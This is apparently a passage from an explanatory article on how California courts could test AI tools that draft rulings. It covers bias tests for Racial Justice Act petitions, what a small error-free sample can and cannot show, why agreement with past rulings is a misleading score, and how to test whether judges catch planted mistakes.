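CalMatters also cites an analysis which found that COMPAS, an older risk-scoring program, was more likely to label Black people as future offenders than white people with similar records. Analysts could find that pattern because COMPAS produces scores, which are easy to compare across thousands of people. A drafting tool might recommend the same result for two defendants but describe one as "evasive" and the other as "nervous" in its prose. A test that counted only recommendations would miss that difference.

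Racial Justice Act petitions need a different test. If a court tested the software by changing Price's race from Black to white, it would also change his legal claim, because a remark about the jungle may appeal to racial bias against a Black defendant but not a white one. The software would be right to treat the two versions differently. A court would instead need to test whether the software can detect when language carries a racial meaning.

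Such a test could draw on the state Supreme Court's *Bankston* decision. One item could have a prosecutor call the defendant an "eager beaver", which normally would not violate the Act. Software that flagged every animal word would fail this item. Another could use the story of the Bengal tiger, which software that searched only for slurs would miss. A third could use the word "thug" by itself. Others could add or remove context, such as the testimony that local people called Price's apartment complex "the Jungle".

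Public defender Elizabeth Lashley-Haynes thinks AI can't do this at all. A few hundred test items, written by lawyers from both sides of these cases, would test that prediction fairly. The items would have to be new, because a model's training data might include discussion of *Bankston*, and the model could then repeat the answer without being able to apply the reasoning to other cases.

Even if the software passed a bias test, Klapper's argument would still be limited. The result would apply only to the version the court tested, and Learned Hand depends on three outside companies that regularly replace their models. The test would also cover only the drafts, not the judges' rulings. If judges corrected unfair drafts more often for some defendants than for others, the court's process would be biased even if the software was not.

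### Sixty motions without an error

Los Angeles officials say they review the tool every quarter, apply the standards they use for law clerks and research attorneys, and test it on motions that judges have already decided. These are sensible ways to find obvious faults, because an experienced attorney can quickly recognise a poor memo.

The court has not said how many motions it uses. Suppose it uses 60, and reviewers find no errors in any of the drafts. A tool that made serious errors in 5 per cent of all motions would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing 60 good drafts in a row (0.95 to the power of 60, or about 0.046). The table shows this chance for other error rates.

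| True error rate | Chance of finding no errors in 60 motions |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 55% |
| 2% | 30% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

By the usual statistical convention, a test that finds no serious errors in 60 motions rules out error rates above about 5 per cent. A court that then used the tool on 10,000 motions a year could still get up to 500 seriously flawed drafts. To rule out rates above 1 per cent, the court would need to test about 300 motions without finding a serious error.

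This assumes that the 60 are a random selection from the work the tool will do. If 55 were summary judgment motions and five were motions to suppress, the result for suppression would depend on those five. A tool that got 45 per cent of suppression motions wrong would still have a one in twenty chance of getting all five right. So the court can't learn much about criminal work from the civil test, however well it goes.

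It also assumes that the reviewers find every error. A reviewer who only reads the draft and follows its links will miss omissions, just as the source check does. Someone has to read the whole file to notice what the draft left out, and a busy court that bought the software to save time may be tempted to skip that step in a test.

Old motions have another weakness as tests, because Learned Hand can draw on samples of a judge's past writing, which might include the judge's ruling on the motion being tested. The draft would then match the ruling because the software already had it. The court could prevent this by removing those rulings first, but it has not said whether it does. The language models' training data could also include published rulings. This is harder to prevent, so recent motions are safer to test with than famous old ones.

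The law-clerk standards at least cover analysis as well as citations. But two reviewers could disagree about whether the same draft shows "sound analysis" or "neutral and judge-ready writing". To compare results from one quarter to the next, a court would need to turn these standards into questions with definite answers, such as whether the draft applied the right test to a request for a lawyer.

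Riverside has said even less about its test. Its chief executive mainly wants to know whether the tool helps staff. Attorneys can answer that from experience, but they might like a tool that saves them two hours a day and never find out what its drafts left out.

### When almost every petition fails

Scoring the tool by how often it agrees with past rulings can be badly misleading when most cases end the same way. Suppose judges denied 950 of 1,000 old petitions from prisoners and let 50 advance. A program that always printed "deny" would agree with the judges in 95 per cent of cases but miss all 50 petitions that advanced.

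Suppose a second program reads the petitions carefully. It recommends advancing 45 of the 50 that advanced, but also 100 that judges denied.

| | Always "deny" | Reads the petitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with past rulings | 95% | 89.5% |
| Found, of the 50 that advanced | 0 | 45 |
| Recommended for advancement, though judges denied them | 0 | 100 |

A court that bought the program with the higher agreement score would get the useless one. The second program creates extra work, because someone has to review 100 petitions that may fail. At the first screening of Racial Justice Act petitions, that work is worth doing to find 45 people who should get a lawyer.

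Some of those 100 might not be mistakes, since judges sometimes apply the wrong legal test, as Tommie Lynex's judge did. If petitions like his were in the sample, a tool would lose points for correctly recommending a lawyer and gain them for repeating the judge's error.

So the court would need a better answer key than its own old rulings. It could ask three people who know the current law, perhaps a retired judge, a public defender and a prosecutor, to decide each test petition independently, without seeing the earlier ruling or the draft. They would sometimes disagree, and those petitions would be worth setting aside, since it makes little sense to mark software wrong where experts differ.

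### A better test

The most important step in testing for omissions would be to have two attorneys read each file, before anyone opened a draft, and list what any sound draft must mention. For Price, the list would include the jungle remark and his request for a lawyer. Other reviewers would then score the draft against the list. This takes longer than checking citations, but it measures the failures a judge is least likely to notice.

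The sample should contain a much larger share of petitions that deserve to advance than the court normally receives. If 5 per cent deserve to advance, a random sample of 60 would include about three of them, too few to estimate how often the tool wrongly recommends denial. A court could choose 150 petitions that should advance and 150 that should not, and report the errors in each group separately. The combined error rate would not predict everyday performance, but the rate in the first group would show how often the tool would have turned away someone with a sound claim.

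Research attorneys should take the same test. Reviewers would grade AI drafts and attorneys' memos together, in the same format and without labels. If the software omitted an important fact in 6 per cent of cases and the attorneys in 9 per cent, McCormack's argument for AI help would look much stronger. If the figures were reversed, the court could decide whether the time saved justified the additional omissions.

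None of this measures what happens when a judge uses the draft. To test that, the court could give some judges closed cases with drafts in which testers had deliberately removed an important fact or changed the legal test. Other judges would decide the same cases without a draft. The comparison would show how often human review, the safeguard Los Angeles officials rely on most, catches a planted mistake, and how much time judges save when they check the drafts properly. The judges would need to know that some drafts contained planted mistakes, which would make them more careful than usual, so they would probably catch a smaller share of mistakes in real cases.

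The court should decide what counts as passing before it sees the results. The National Center for State Courts, which advises state judiciaries, takes a similar position in *Responsible by design*, its description of a training session on testing AI tools. The session covers acceptable error rates for different uses and recommends testing before and after launch. It concerns tools for the public, but the same reasoning applies to drafts written for judges. An error rate that is tolerable for a summary of a discovery dispute could be far too high for a draft that denies a prisoner a lawyer.

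It also matters who runs the test. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *There's No Free Benchmark*, warn that interested parties can capture or weaken legal AI benchmarks. A vendor that chooses the test motions can choose easy ones. A court that has already spent $314,000 also has some interest in a good result, though a weaker one. Martin and Ho report that the makers of Westlaw and Lexis declined to take part in some comparisons of legal products. Courts may therefore need to make participation a condition of the contract.

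Martin and Ho propose a secure testing environment where judges could put the same question to several models, inspect the steps each one took, and compare the answers with known outcomes. It would record the model and version every time, because an update could change the results.

Such a system need not be expensive. Stanford built one by lightly modifying free software. One or two full-time engineers, with some part-time help, run it for nearly 40,000 students and staff, and the models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month. Attorneys' time would probably cost more. If reading the file, listing its important facts and grading the draft took three hours for each petition, a test with 300 petitions would take 900 hours, or more than five months of one research attorney's work.
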